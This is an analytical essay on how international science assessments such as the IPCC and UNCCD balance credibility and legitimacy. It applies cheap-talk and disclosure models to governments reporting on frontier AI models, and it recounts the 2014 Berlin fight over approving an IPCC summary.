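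Credibility, legitimacy and acceptance are judgements by particular people, so calling a report "credible" means little without saying to whom. In an example from Cash and colleagues, state officials believe a state geological survey's study of an aquifer because the survey employs the best geologists in the state. Local landowners don't believe it because they think those geologists don't understand conditions on their land. Audiences differ even within one country's general public. *There is not one public* (Bhatti and Wald, 2026) surveyed 927 Americans and found five groups that rated scientists' competence, integrity and goodwill differently.

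Most audiences cannot check a technical claim themselves, so they judge it by who took part, which organisations backed the work and whether interests seem to have decided the result. They are also more likely to believe a source that others already believe. A foreign ministry reading an evaluation of an AI model would probably have little else to judge it by. This makes credibility hard to separate from legitimacy, because audiences use the same list of names as evidence for both.

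Cash and colleagues claim that an assessment fails if any of the three qualities falls below a minimum. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s fell short on relevance. The parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions its scientists asked and largely ignored the assessment. The Global Environmental Assessment project, a related research programme, applied the same ideas to international reports, and Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues published its results as a book in 2006. In a draft that Cash and colleagues quote, the project's researchers warned that developing countries might disregard even an assessment they found relevant and credible if they believed nobody had considered their concerns.

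### Organisations that answer to both sides

The UNCCD's Science-Policy Interface is modelled on the "boundary organisation", which is supposed to secure all three qualities together. Scientists and officials each stay answerable to their own community, so the scientists' colleagues can object if politics distorts the science, and the officials' superiors can if the work is of no use to them.

Cash and colleagues found a working example in south-west Nebraska, where farmers draw on a shrinking aquifer. From the 1970s the manager of a local water district and the county's agricultural adviser acted as brokers in building computer models of the groundwater. Farmers and state managers supplied the questions, such as what would happen if pumping were capped or farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists built the models and submitted their work to peer review, and district technicians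 measured the wells. The manager answered to voters and state agencies, and the adviser to county committees and the state university. Several districts in Texas had no such brokers. By the late 1990s they knew they had to limit pumping but lacked the models to persuade their constituents. The two areas presumably differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

A committee of officials is not by itself a boundary organisation, because all its members answer to governments. The Science-Policy Interface comes closer, but its scientists do not answer to an independent group of their own.

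Akhtar-Schuster and colleagues concede that critics have found gaps in the model, including its neglect of power and of groups other than states and scientists. Both gaps would matter for frontier AI, because companies hold much of the evidence and a few states have authority over those companies. The basic model also has only one policy side, whereas a treaty can have nearly two hundred governments. Nebraska's farmers and officials disagreed about pumping, but they shared an aquifer and a state legislature. Rival governments have no shared authority that a broker could answer to.

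### From an accurate report to action

Discussions of whether an assessment "worked" often fail to distinguish five outcomes: the report is accurate, scientists believe it, governments think it fair, governments accept it as common ground, and governments act on it. Each of the first four can occur without the next.

Alfred Wegener correctly argued in 1912 that the continents had moved, but most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. In the IPCC's early years, the organisers prioritised scientific credibility through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but participants from developing countries began to question how few of their scientists and perspectives the process included.

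The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming illustrates the last two gaps. Governments approved its summary line by line in October 2018. *The Politics of Science in International Climate Cooperation*, the abstract of a research project, recounts that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to endorse the report two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice. Outsiders cannot know whether those four governments privately thought the procedure fair, but all of them had had the chance to contest every sentence of the summary. In Glasgow in 2021, the parties formally recognised one of the report's main findings, that holding warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030. Emissions from fossil fuels then rose in each of the next three years.

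Governments can also accept a claim that specialists don't find credible. The UNCCD's members accepted a definition of desertification that many scientists reject, and built a treaty on it. A committee of officials could likewise produce a statement about AI that every government accepted but few specialists believed. Negotiators might find such a statement useful for a while, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which systems are dangerous.

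### Does government involvement cost credibility?

The usual case against staffing an assessment with officials is that it makes the assessment more legitimate but less credible. If governments take part, the work is more likely to answer their questions and they are more likely to think it fair, but readers also have a reason to suspect that politics has shaped the science. Keeping governments out removes that suspicion, but scientists may then ask the wrong questions and governments may reject a process they had no part in. Cash and colleagues describe the effects of both including and excluding governments. By Akhtar-Schuster and colleagues' account, the UNCCD handled this trade-off badly when it put regional balance before competence in choosing experts.

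Cash and colleagues also describe cases in which credibility and legitimacy increased together. Scientists from developing countries may bring knowledge that an assessment dominated by rich countries lacks, and their presence gives more governments a stake in the result. A forecasting centre for the US-affiliated Pacific islands used local agencies' records in its predictions of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall. Local managers found the forecasts more believable partly for that reason, and considered the process fair because they took part in it.

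*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that a leading AI research conference should organise agreement among scientists, and it makes a similar claim about the IPCC. It argues that the panel's credibility begins with governments being deeply involved in selecting experts and setting the scope, provided that the scientists stay independent. But Bommasani defines credibility and legitimacy differently from Cash and colleagues. A process is legitimate if it reflects expertise and scientists can easily join it, and a consensus is credible if it comes from a legitimate process, rests on evidence and is free of outside coercion. Under these definitions, credibility and legitimacy rise together almost automatically, and fairness to governments plays little part in either. A committee whose members take instructions would also fail the requirement that consensus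 be free of outside coercion.

An assessment's credibility depends heavily on which job governments do in it. In the American national assessment of climate change, regional groups of interested parties helped set the agenda before a more select group of experts did the analysis. Officials who help choose the questions have less opportunity to distort the answers than officials who edit the findings, but they can distort the assessment just as effectively by leaving out an awkward question.

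The effect also depends on the audience. If a Chinese official sits on a committee that tests an AI model, the result might be more credible in Beijing, where the official's colleagues can ask how the tests went, and less credible in Washington. Governments would then be trading credibility in one capital for credibility in another, which is probably a harder problem for frontier AI than the trade-off between credibility and legitimacy.

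### Explaining success after the fact

A more basic objection is that analysts can use the three-part framework to explain any outcome once they know it. They can say that a report governments ignored had too little of one quality, and that one governments used had enough of all three. Cash and colleagues make this easy, because they say that the minimum level of each quality varies by issue and over time, claim only that such levels exist, and have found no formula for balancing the three. To test the framework properly, researchers would have to measure what each audience thought before the decision and then check whether those measurements predicted it.

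Stephen Posner, Emily McKenzie and Taylor Ricketts compared 15 regional cases in which planners had used the same software to estimate the benefits people get from nature. According to the University of Vermont's *Why does some research lead to changes in public policy*, they combined surveys of decision-makers with expert reviews of cases with different levels of policy impact. Legitimacy was associated with impact more often than credibility or relevance was. That fits the view that fairness matters more than scientists tend to assume. But 15 cases is a small sample, and people who adopted a plan may remember the process behind it as fair.

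Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, doubt that these are the right qualities. After more than seventy interviews with policymakers, they concluded that the framework mainly reflects scientists' views, and proposed applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Tangney (2017), in *What use is CRELE?*, replied that both frameworks contain ambiguities, but that interviews about what policymakers want should not alone decide what advice ought to be like. CRELE, though flawed, at least points to the right priorities. Tangney's point matters especially for AI, since a minister might well prefer a prompt and readable report to a sound one.

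The framework is therefore more useful as a set of questions than as a theory. The designers of an AI committee cannot use it to work out how much credibility they would lose by giving governments another seat.

### What the experiments and surveys measure

Web searches found no study that directly tests whether people trust an international assessment less when governments nominate its authors or approve its text, or when its authors come from a particular country. The searches covered the effect of government approval on trust in IPCC reports, and of authors' nationality on trust in international reports. The nearest study is about how authors behave.

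Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined government comments on the draft summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. They traced each comment to the chapters behind the passage it addressed and calculated what share of those chapters' authors worked in the commenting government's country. Their main analysis covers about 3,640 comments and accounts for the possibility that some governments write better comments in general and that some passages attract more changes.

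Authors accepted roughly three comments in ten. In the statistical model, the chance of acceptance is 43 per cent if none of the academic authors worked in the commenting country, and 63 per cent if about a third of them did. On a passage about energy demand, where British academics made up 12 per cent of the team, a British comment's chance of acceptance rose by about nine percentage points. Crippa and Bayer attribute the pattern to career incentives, since governments hand out appointments and research money. They see no sign of direct pressure on authors.

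An innocent explanation remains possible. A country with many experts on a topic may also send better comments on it, and comparing governments' general records does not rule this out. Crippa and Bayer controlled for the length, readability and technicality of comments, but those are crude measures of whether a comment is right.

The link was not statistically significant for authors who were not researchers, a group that includes ministry staff. This is only weak evidence that officials can be trusted to judge their own government's comments impartially. Only about 5 per cent of the authors worked for ministries, Crippa and Bayer grouped these officials with employees of companies and international organisations, and none of them sat as a government's representative.

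Crippa and Bayer also ran a survey experiment. They invited 1,201 current and former IPCC authors, of whom 225 took the survey and 167 took part in the experiment. These 167 judged invented government comments on six invented draft statements, with each comment attributed to a randomly chosen government. They were about five percentage points less likely to accept a comment attributed to their home government, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting an effect of that size would have taken around 400 people. Crippa and Bayer suggest that authors favour their home government only when they can disguise it, as they can in a real review because they decide in teams and can cite the full report as justification. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it to explain a result they had not expected.

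Other experiments measure trust directly, but among the public and for sources other than international assessments. Sanz-Menéndez and Cruz-Castro (2019), in *The credibility of scientific communication sources regarding climate change*, presented a representative sample of Spaniards with information on carbon dioxide emissions. The information came from different institutions, including the government, business associations, international bodies and research institutes, and its credibility varied with the institution. In a press release from CSIC (2019), Spain's national research council, Sanz-Menéndez concluded that scientific institutions must protect their autonomy from the interests of governments and companies. *The impact of politicized and costly climate policies on trust* reports another experiment, in which people trusted climate information less when a political party, whichever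 it was, backed the related policy. The party's backing did not change their support for the policy.

These results make it plausible that visible government control lowers the public's trust in an assessment. They are much weaker evidence about diplomats, who may distrust a report because their own government had no part in it. Researchers could test this by showing officials from several countries the same finding about an AI model, while varying who had nominated the authors, where the authors worked and whether governments had approved the text. They would ask separately whether the finding was sound, whether the process was fair and whether the official's government could treat the finding as common ground. Nobody seems to have tried this, perhaps because such officials are few and hard to recruit.

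## When a rival government's expert can be believed

No one has yet run such an experiment on officials, so the best guide to how they should read a rival's findings comes from economics. Since the early 1980s, game theorists have studied decision-makers who rely on a better-informed person with a stake in the outcome, such as an investor listening to a stockbroker. A government that hears a foreign delegate describe a foreign AI model is in much the same position. The theory assumes that both sides act rationally, so it is a better guide to what a suspicious reader can safely conclude than to how delegates behave.

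### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets up the basic model. An adviser knows a fact that the reader does not and sends the reader a message. The reader then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" because sending it takes no money or effort and the reader cannot check it.

Suppose the fact, t, is how safe an AI system is, from 0 for a system that nobody should run to 1 for a harmless one. Before hearing any advice, the treaty parties think every value equally likely. They then decide how much freedom, a, to allow the developer. They want freedom to match safety, so their loss is (a − t)². The developer's home government would like a bit more freedom, so its loss is (a − t − b)², where b is the government's bias.

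An exact report cannot be believed. With b = 0.1, a government whose system has a safety of 0.5 would report 0.6 if the parties believed its figures. If they subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would report 0.7. Vaguer messages can work, because they leave no room for a slight exaggeration. Suppose the government can only call a system "unsafe" or "safe", and the parties take "unsafe" to mean between 0 and 0.3. They respond to each message with the midpoint of its range, which is 0.15 for "unsafe" and 0.65 for "safe". A government whose system is at exactly 0.3 wants a decision of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. Below 0.3 it does better by saying "unsafe", and above 0.3 by saying "safe", so it gains nothing by lying.

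The same reasoning limits the number of messages. For the adviser to be indifferent at every dividing point, each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals cover NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N messages can work only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table applies this rule. The error is the average of (a − t)², and with no advice it would be 0.083.

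| Bias b | Most messages possible | Dividing points | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At b = 0.1 the advice still removes more than half of the error. At b = 0.25 the adviser can convey nothing, however much it knows. These figures are the best case. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of experiments on the model, points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the reader ignores every message, so the adviser has no reason to send a meaningful one. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this interval form exist, and the theorem still holds.

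When a state reports on its own AI industry, b is the difference between the decision it would want and the decision the other parties would want if everyone knew the facts. Tax revenue and strategic advantage both increase it. Even a sincere delegate can have a large b, for example by believing that the benefits of a system justify more risk than foreigners would accept. Nobody has measured b for any government, but a disagreement of a quarter of the distance between a ban and complete freedom is not extreme, and many governments are probably that far apart.

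The bias also depends on the question. A government may care a lot whether a committee calls a model dangerous, but much less whether it reports that the model answered 70 per cent of a set of chemistry questions. Delegates with a stake in the outcome should therefore answer narrow questions more honestly, at least until they work out which rules will follow from the answers.

Bad news in the host's reports is more informative than good news. At b = 0.1, "unsafe" places a system in the bottom 30 per cent of the scale, while "safe" places it anywhere in the top 70 per cent. But the other parties can interpret the reports this way only if they know the direction of the bias. A host government might exaggerate a model's abilities to impress investors or deter an enemy, and play them down when regulation is on the agenda. A foreign ministry that cannot tell which motive is stronger does not know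 how to correct for the bias.

The host also loses from this distrust. At b = 0.25 its expected loss is 0.146, because the parties decide without usable information. If the host could commit to telling the truth, its loss would fall to 0.0625. A government confident that its companies' systems are mostly safe has even more to gain. Accepting outside checks can therefore be in a host's interest.

### A second adviser with the opposite interest

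A committee hears from more than one government, and rivals might deter each other from misleading it. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, analysed two advisers who both know the truth and speak in turn, each hearing the other. If both are biased in the same direction, the more biased one is useless. In one example, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9. Consulting only the less biased adviser gives an expected error of 0.0083. The best equilibrium in which both advisers' messages matter gives 0.0247, about three times as much, because the more biased adviser's presence distorts what the other can credibly convey.

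Opposed biases produce a much better result. Suppose a rival, which wants a system restricted more than the other parties do, reports how safe the system is. The host, with b = 0.1, may then object with its own figure. The parties accept the host's figure only if it is at least 0.2 above the rival's, and otherwise they accept the rival's. If the true value is 0.5 and the rival reports 0.5, the smallest objection that would succeed is 0.7. The host wants 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it lets the report stand. If the rival reports 0.45 instead, the host gains by objecting with 0.65. The rival likes that decision less than 0.5, so it tells the truth.

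This works for every value below 1 − 2b, or 0.8 in the example. Above 0.8, a successful objection would have to go past the top of the scale, so the parties learn only that the value lies between 0.8 and 1. The expected error falls from 0.031 with the host alone to less than 0.001. *A model of expertise* (2001), the version Krishna and Morgan published two years later, found that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal everything. But if both advisers are extremists, which in this model means a bias of at least a half in either direction, they reveal nothing, even when their biases are opposed.

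A treaty committee could meet some of these conditions. Delegates speak in turn and hear each other, and a chair could insist that a host answer a specific allegation. Most treaty parties have no frontier company, so they could act as the decision-maker. Rival governments also have a motive to correct each other, but both advisers have to know the truth. A Chinese delegate who has never had access to an American company's unreleased model cannot say what it can do, and the American delegate knows this.

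The United States and China may also have the same bias on some questions. Their interests would probably be opposed if a committee were assessing one Chinese model. But if it were assessing whether frontier models in general are dangerous enough to restrict, both governments might prefer a finding of low risk, because both have AI companies to protect. Countries without such companies would then learn little from the two agreeing that the risk was small.

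Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that several questions can be easier to handle than one. When there is more than one adviser and the fact at issue has more than one dimension, it is nearly always possible to get the advisers to reveal everything they know, however large the conflict of interest. This works by relying on each adviser only where its interests match the reader's. If one government wants the committee to understate the risk of cyberattacks but is neutral about biological weapons, and another wants it to understate the risk of biological weapons but is neutral about cyberattacks, the committee can ask each about the risk on which it is neutral. In practice, a government may be neutral only about some combination of the two risks, and the committee would have to know each government's preferences well enough to identify that combination.

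Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested a simplified version in the laboratory, with two possible values on each of two dimensions, in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. Readers learned more from two senders than from one, but how much depended on whether a sender and the reader had the same interests on a dimension and on how many messages the senders could choose from.

A committee could use this idea when it allocates work, for instance by not assigning host governments the questions that matter most to their companies. But both advisers must still know the answers. Results like Krishna and Morgan's and Battaglini's also depend on the advisers observing the same facts, so a mismatch between their reports is a sign of lying. However, two honest laboratories testing the same AI model can easily get different scores.

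### Evidence that a reader can check

However, a government that can withhold evidence but cannot fake it has reason to show all but the worst results. Suppose a standard test grades models from 1, the safest, to 5, and a host government may either show the certified grade or stay silent. If the other parties assumed silence meant an average grade of 3, hosts with a 1 or a 2 would show their results. Silence would then mean a 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4, so a host with a 3 would show its result too. By the same logic, so would a host with a 4. Only hosts with a 5 would have any reason to stay silent, so the other parties would take silence to mean a 5.

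*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that a reader may get the whole truth from a single interested party, with no competitor, if the reader is strategically sophisticated, understands the relevant variables and knows what that party wants. If the reader lacks that sophistication or knowledge, adding competitors does not generally solve the problem. Competition can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica put it, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

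Rival governments seem to meet that condition better than almost anyone, since bad news about an American model suits China and good news suits the United States. But the party that wants the truth known must also hold the evidence, and the developer holds most of the evidence about a frontier model. Outsiders may not know which tests the company ran, so they cannot tell that a result is missing. A committee could partly fix this by agreeing in advance on tests that every host must report. A missing result would then count against the host. Governments would presumably fight over which tests to include, but they could do so before they knew whose model would do badly.

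Much of the evidence could be checked only in part and could not be invented freely. Vaccari (2023) observes that people can often misreport such information with reasonable effort. For example, a company could test a model without the software tools that make it most capable, then report the score accurately. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) studied an adviser who investigates in secret and has limited ability to misreport the findings. In equilibrium, the reader is as sceptical as possible about every claim and therefore learns everything the adviser discovered. The adviser benefits when its claims become easier to verify, for much the same reason that the biased host would gain from committing itself to telling the truth.

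### Consensus, majority votes and reluctant signatures

So far the reader has been separate from the advisers, but in a committee of officials the delegates also have to agree on a text. Suppose three delegations are negotiating the value of X in the sentence "The risk of this harm is at least X per cent." The delegation from the developer's host country will accept no figure above 5, a second delegation will accept up to 20, and a third, from a rival of the host, will accept up to 40. Any delegation that accepts a high figure also accepts a lower one. The committee will therefore settle on 5 if all three must agree, or 20 if two votes are enough.

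The majority figure is harder to manipulate than the consensus figure. If the host pretends that it can accept only 1 per cent, the consensus figure falls to 1, but a majority still supports 20. However, an outvoted host can ignore the finding, and a treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without the states where the AI companies are based. The desertification committee is to approve its report summaries by consensus, while some chemicals committees can vote as a last resort.

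The consensus figure, "at least 5 per cent", is the strongest claim the least willing delegation would sign, so a reader who takes it as the committee's best estimate will be misled. It is compatible with a risk of 40 per cent, and the other two delegations would have signed something stronger. Readers would learn more from all three delegations' figures than from either the consensus or the majority text, but delegations that expected publication might choose their figures to influence readers.

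Yet the weak text is valuable evidence because the host signed it. Suppose a reader initially puts the probability that a system is dangerous at 50 per cent. The rival would sign a statement calling the system dangerous in 95 per cent of cases if the statement were true and in 80 per cent if it were false, because the statement suits the rival either way. By Bayes' rule, the rival's signature raises the probability of danger to only 54 per cent. The host would sign in 60 per cent of cases if the statement were true and in 5 per cent if it were false, so its signature raises the probability to 92 per cent. Adding the rival's signature to the host's raises it only to 93. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a party signs against its interest mainly because the facts leave it little choice.

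The best theoretical argument for a committee of officials is that their signatures can give other governments some of what their own government knows without exposing its secrets. An American official needs the US government's permission to sign a finding about an American model, and that government may have seen confidential test results that it would never hand over. If an American professor serving in a personal capacity signs the same finding, readers learn only what one professor thinks. The official's signature is more informative because the government can instruct its delegates, although that power is also the usual objection to a committee of officials.

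The argument works only if the host could have refused without severe consequences and received no favour in return for signing. The finding also has to matter. A government loses nothing by signing a text that invites "Parties that wish to do so" to consider some conclusions, so its signature is poor evidence of anything. A refusal is less informative than a signature. With the same invented numbers, the host's refusal would lower the probability of danger only from 50 to 30 per cent, since the host would often refuse to sign a true statement too. A committee that works by consensus would therefore produce strong evidence when it agreed on an unwelcome finding, but weak evidence when it failed to agree.

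Requiring unanimity can also make a group's judgement worse, even if every member wants the right answer. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). A juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who realises this will reason that, when their vote matters, the other eleven saw evidence of guilt. It then makes sense to convict despite private doubts. But if all the jurors reason this way, their votes no longer reliably reflect what they saw.

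Their model can be applied to a committee of eleven experts who must decide whether a system is dangerous. At the outset, the system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each expert's private reading of the evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, and the experts consider both kinds of mistake equally bad. Under majority rule they can vote according to their readings, and the committee errs in about 1 per cent of cases. If a finding of danger needs all eleven votes, honest voting is not an equilibrium. In the symmetric equilibrium where votes still depend on the evidence, an expert whose reading indicated safety votes "dangerous" about 79 per cent of the time. The committee then finds about 14 per cent of safe systems dangerous and misses about 37 per cent of dangerous ones.

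Real delegates differ from the model's jurors in two ways. They talk before they decide, and experts who all wanted the truth could avoid the problem by pooling their readings. Their governments also want particular answers, so a reluctant host is more likely to block a true finding than to endorse a false one. Still, the jury model shows a weakness in the argument from signatures. A small country's delegate may sign because everybody else seems convinced, and twenty such signatures can carry little more information than one.

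### Reputation, norms and ignorance

In the basic version of these models, the adviser speaks once and never meets the reader again, but governments on an AI committee would deal with each other for years. A delegation caught misreporting would find it harder to persuade the others next time. Other governments may soon be able to check a claim about frontier AI, because an AI model that a government called harmless in March could be in public use by the summer. But a government might decide that one large military or commercial advantage is worth a damaged reputation, and some false statements about secret systems would never be discovered.

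Concern for reputation can also distort advice. *Professional Advice* (2005) models an expert who has no stake in the decision and wants only to look well informed. Readers judge the expert by comparing the advice with what later happens. In equilibrium, the expert conveys no more than two distinct messages, even if the expert's information is much richer. When such experts speak one after another, they start to echo earlier speakers and the group stops learning. A committee of respected scientists could have this problem even without government interference, and collecting their written judgements before the discussion would probably help.

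Most people also dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, adds a penalty for misreporting to the cheap-talk model and finds that such penalties can let more information through. A scientist with colleagues abroad has a professional reputation to protect, so a delegate from a national laboratory presumably has more to lose by lying than a career diplomat does. This is one reason the competence requirement in treaties such as the UNCCD matters.

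Experiments give some support to this optimism. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, note that people in communication experiments persistently share more information than the theory predicts. Their own experiment separated a preference for honesty from strategic thinking. They found that people who told the truth in a strategic setting were, in the vast majority of cases, doing what was best for themselves given their beliefs about their opponents. This is less reassuring, because it suggests that much of the honesty would disappear if those beliefs changed. The participants in these experiments were also not acting on a government's instructions.

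A delegate may also not know the answer. The models mostly assume a well-informed adviser, but an official from a science ministry may have seen nothing beyond a company's published summary. This weakens the argument about checkable evidence, because silence no longer proves that there is something to hide. It also gives a government a reason to stay ignorant. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) shows that, under fairly general conditions, an adviser who would withhold some of what it learned does better to study the matter in less detail. A host government that expected to report to a treaty committee could skip the most awkward tests, then send a delegate who truthfully said that no such results existed.

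## Writing a report and approving it: how other treaties divide the work

In the economic models of advice, a government can influence a committee only through what its delegate says or conceals. Treaties give governments other opportunities for influence, both before any expert has looked at the evidence and after the experts have finished. The climate, biodiversity, chemicals and ozone regimes combine these opportunities differently, and three of the four have had a well-known dispute over the results.

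### Where governments can enter an assessment

Governments can help choose the question and the authors, review the drafts, approve the summary and decide what policy should follow. The IPCC involves them in all of these steps except the policy decision, which the parties to the climate convention make.

Under the IPCC's procedures, as set out in IPCC (2013), invited experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The panel of government delegates then agrees on the report's scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected bureau of the relevant working group selects them. The bureau can also select people who weren't nominated if it knows their publications. Only experts comment on the first draft of the chapters. Both experts and governments comment on the second, and each government must send a single integrated set of comments.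 The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so outsiders can check who asked for what.

| Body | Question | Experts | Drafts | Final wording | Policy conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | Governments agree the outline, schedule and budget | Governments and observers nominate, the bureau selects | Governments comment | Governments approve the summary line by line | Parties to the climate convention |
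| IPBES (biodiversity) | Governments help to define it | Governments and others nominate | Governments comment | Governments approve the summary | Governments and the biodiversity treaties |
| Stockholm Convention review committee (chemicals) | Any party can propose a substance | Governments designate the members | Parties send information and comments | The committee decides, by vote if necessary | The COP |
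| Montreal Protocol methyl bromide committee (ozone) | A government applies for an exemption for its own users | Governments nominate, members serve in a personal capacity | The applicant can supply more evidence | The experts decide | The Meeting of the Parties |

Governments pay for these reports and have to act on them, so under every treaty they choose the subject and draw the policy conclusions. The treaties differ most in who controls the wording.

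Choosing the question gives governments only limited control over what a report says. When the IPCC planned its fifth assessment in 2009, a number of governments asked what it would take to keep warming below particular limits, usually 2°C. *Changing climate change* traces the history of the "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given limit. It finds no sign in the planning documents that anyone was specifically interested in that idea. The scientists reported findings on cumulative emissions anyway.

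### How the IPCC approves a summary

The IPCC has three levels of endorsement (IPCC, 2024). "Approval" means that governments have agreed a text line by line, and it applies to summaries for policymakers. "Adoption" means that they have agreed it section by section, and it applies to the longer text of the synthesis report that closes each cycle. "Acceptance" applies to the full chapters, and means that they give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject, though governments have not gone through them in detail. A government can formally accept a report and still refuse to treat its findings as common ground, as Saudi Arabia and three others did with the report on 1.5°C.

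Approval of a working group's summary goes roughly as follows.

1. The working group's co-chairs, who are scientists, draft the summary while the authors are still writing the chapters. Governments and outside experts comment on the summary and the chapters at the same time.
2. The co-chairs circulate a final draft of the summary, and governments send another round of written comments.
3. The authors revise the summary to deal with these comments before the meeting.
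4. Delegates and authors meet, usually for about a week, and take the summary one sentence at a time. Delegates repeat their written comments, raise new ones or propose wording. The authors explain the evidence and suggest revisions on the spot.
5. If the meeting gets stuck, the co-chairs send the passage to a contact group, a smaller closed meeting of delegates and authors, which tries to bring back something everybody can live with.
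6. Once nobody objects any longer, the working group approves the summary and accepts the chapters. The full panel must then accept the result. It can record substantial disagreements but cannot change the summary.

The authors' main protection is a rule that the summary must be consistent with the chapters. If a delegate proposes a sentence that contradicts the evidence, the authors can point to the chapter and refuse. The rule helps much less against deletions, because leaving a finding out of the summary doesn't contradict the chapters. The authors may also still have to alter a chapter after acceptance to match the approved summary, although they must list such changes in writing.

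Deleting text from the summary matters because few people read the chapters. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, says the summary is the most widely read and influential part of the IPCC's writing and supplies material for ministers' speeches and climate negotiations. Governments take some responsibility for what the summary says in return for their power over it. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, describe approval as a source of "ownership" and a key element in the IPCC's perceived success. The UNCCD evidently wants something similar, since it has just given its own committee of officials the power to approve summaries.

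### Berlin, April 2014

The best-documented fight over approval concerns two or three pages of text. Working Group III, which assesses ways of cutting emissions, met in Berlin to approve its part of the fifth assessment. Government representatives from 107 countries attended, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). One section of the summary they were there to approve covered international cooperation, including the climate agreements those governments had negotiated with each other.

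Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, and Zou Ji had led the chapter on which this section was based. Five days after the meeting, Stavins wrote to the co-chairs, and he later published the letter. According to *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014), the authors revised their draft over several months in response to governments' comments and finished it early on the Monday. The plenary did not reach it until about ten o'clock on Friday night. Delegates were unwilling to discuss it there, so the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to work on it. The group met at about eleven and finished after one in the morning. It removed almost 75 per cent of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the bold headings. The plenary approved the rest at around three.

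Stavins did not blame any one country or bloc. Nearly all the states in the group, rich and poor, large and small, treated text as unacceptable if it conflicted with their position in the climate talks. More than once, one or two countries got a sentence removed. Several of the delegates, perhaps most, had introduced themselves as climate negotiators. The IPCC was therefore asking them to approve a critical review of research about their own work, which Stavins called an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". In a follow-up post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that doubts about the text's scientific validity were not the reason governments cut it.

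The co-chairs, Ottmar Edenhofer, Ramón Pichs-Madruga and Youba Sokona, replied on 28 April. In the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), they confirmed that parts of the text were cut because governments were unlikely to approve all the findings. But they pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the approved version, and they considered it scientifically credible and useful. It represented "the current consensus between governments", even if scientists would have liked a much broader one. The deletions did not affect the longer technical summary or the chapters, where the fuller account remained available.

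Stavins and the co-chairs agree on nearly all the facts. Stavins limited his complaint to the one section and said that the chapters had kept their full scientific integrity. The dispute is over whether a document can be called a summary of the science if it includes only findings that no government objects to. The co-chairs' point about the authors' consent is weaker than it looks, because an author can agree at one in the morning that the remaining sentences are true and still think the deleted ones were important. The authors also probably had to choose between the shortened section and no section at all.

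Stavins wanted the IPCC to stop asking country representatives to approve unanimously any text on international cooperation, and to publicise the technical summary and the chapters' own summaries instead. Edenhofer also had reservations about the existing system. Later that year he and other leading authors discussed the deleted material and the strengths and weaknesses of the process in a *Science* article, which the Potsdam Institute summarised under the headline *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). He and Stavins afterwards contributed to Chan, Carraro and colleagues (2016), a paper on the IPCC.

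### What approval does to a text

The bad night in Berlin may or may not have been typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares drafts with final texts for all eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew between the draft sent to governments and the approved version, by 17 to 53 per cent. Even the Berlin summary grew by 27 per cent overall.

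The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, a cut of 66 per cent. Stavins's higher percentage starts from the later draft that the authors completed in Berlin, so the two are compatible. The same summary lost three figures and ten panels that showed emissions for countries grouped by region or income. Such groupings bear directly on who should pay for cutting emissions. A section introducing approaches to the problem, including its ethics, grew from 911 words to 1,027.

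Some politically sensitive passages grew longer instead of being cut. In the 2013 summary on the physical science, the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275, and one on the supposed pause in warming, which newspapers had seized on before the meeting, grew from 54 to 128. In the 2014 summary on impacts, the findings on global economic damage more than doubled in length after the press had covered a leaked draft. Delegates seem to have wanted more explanation when they expected awkward questions at home, whereas they cut text that classified their countries or judged their agreements.

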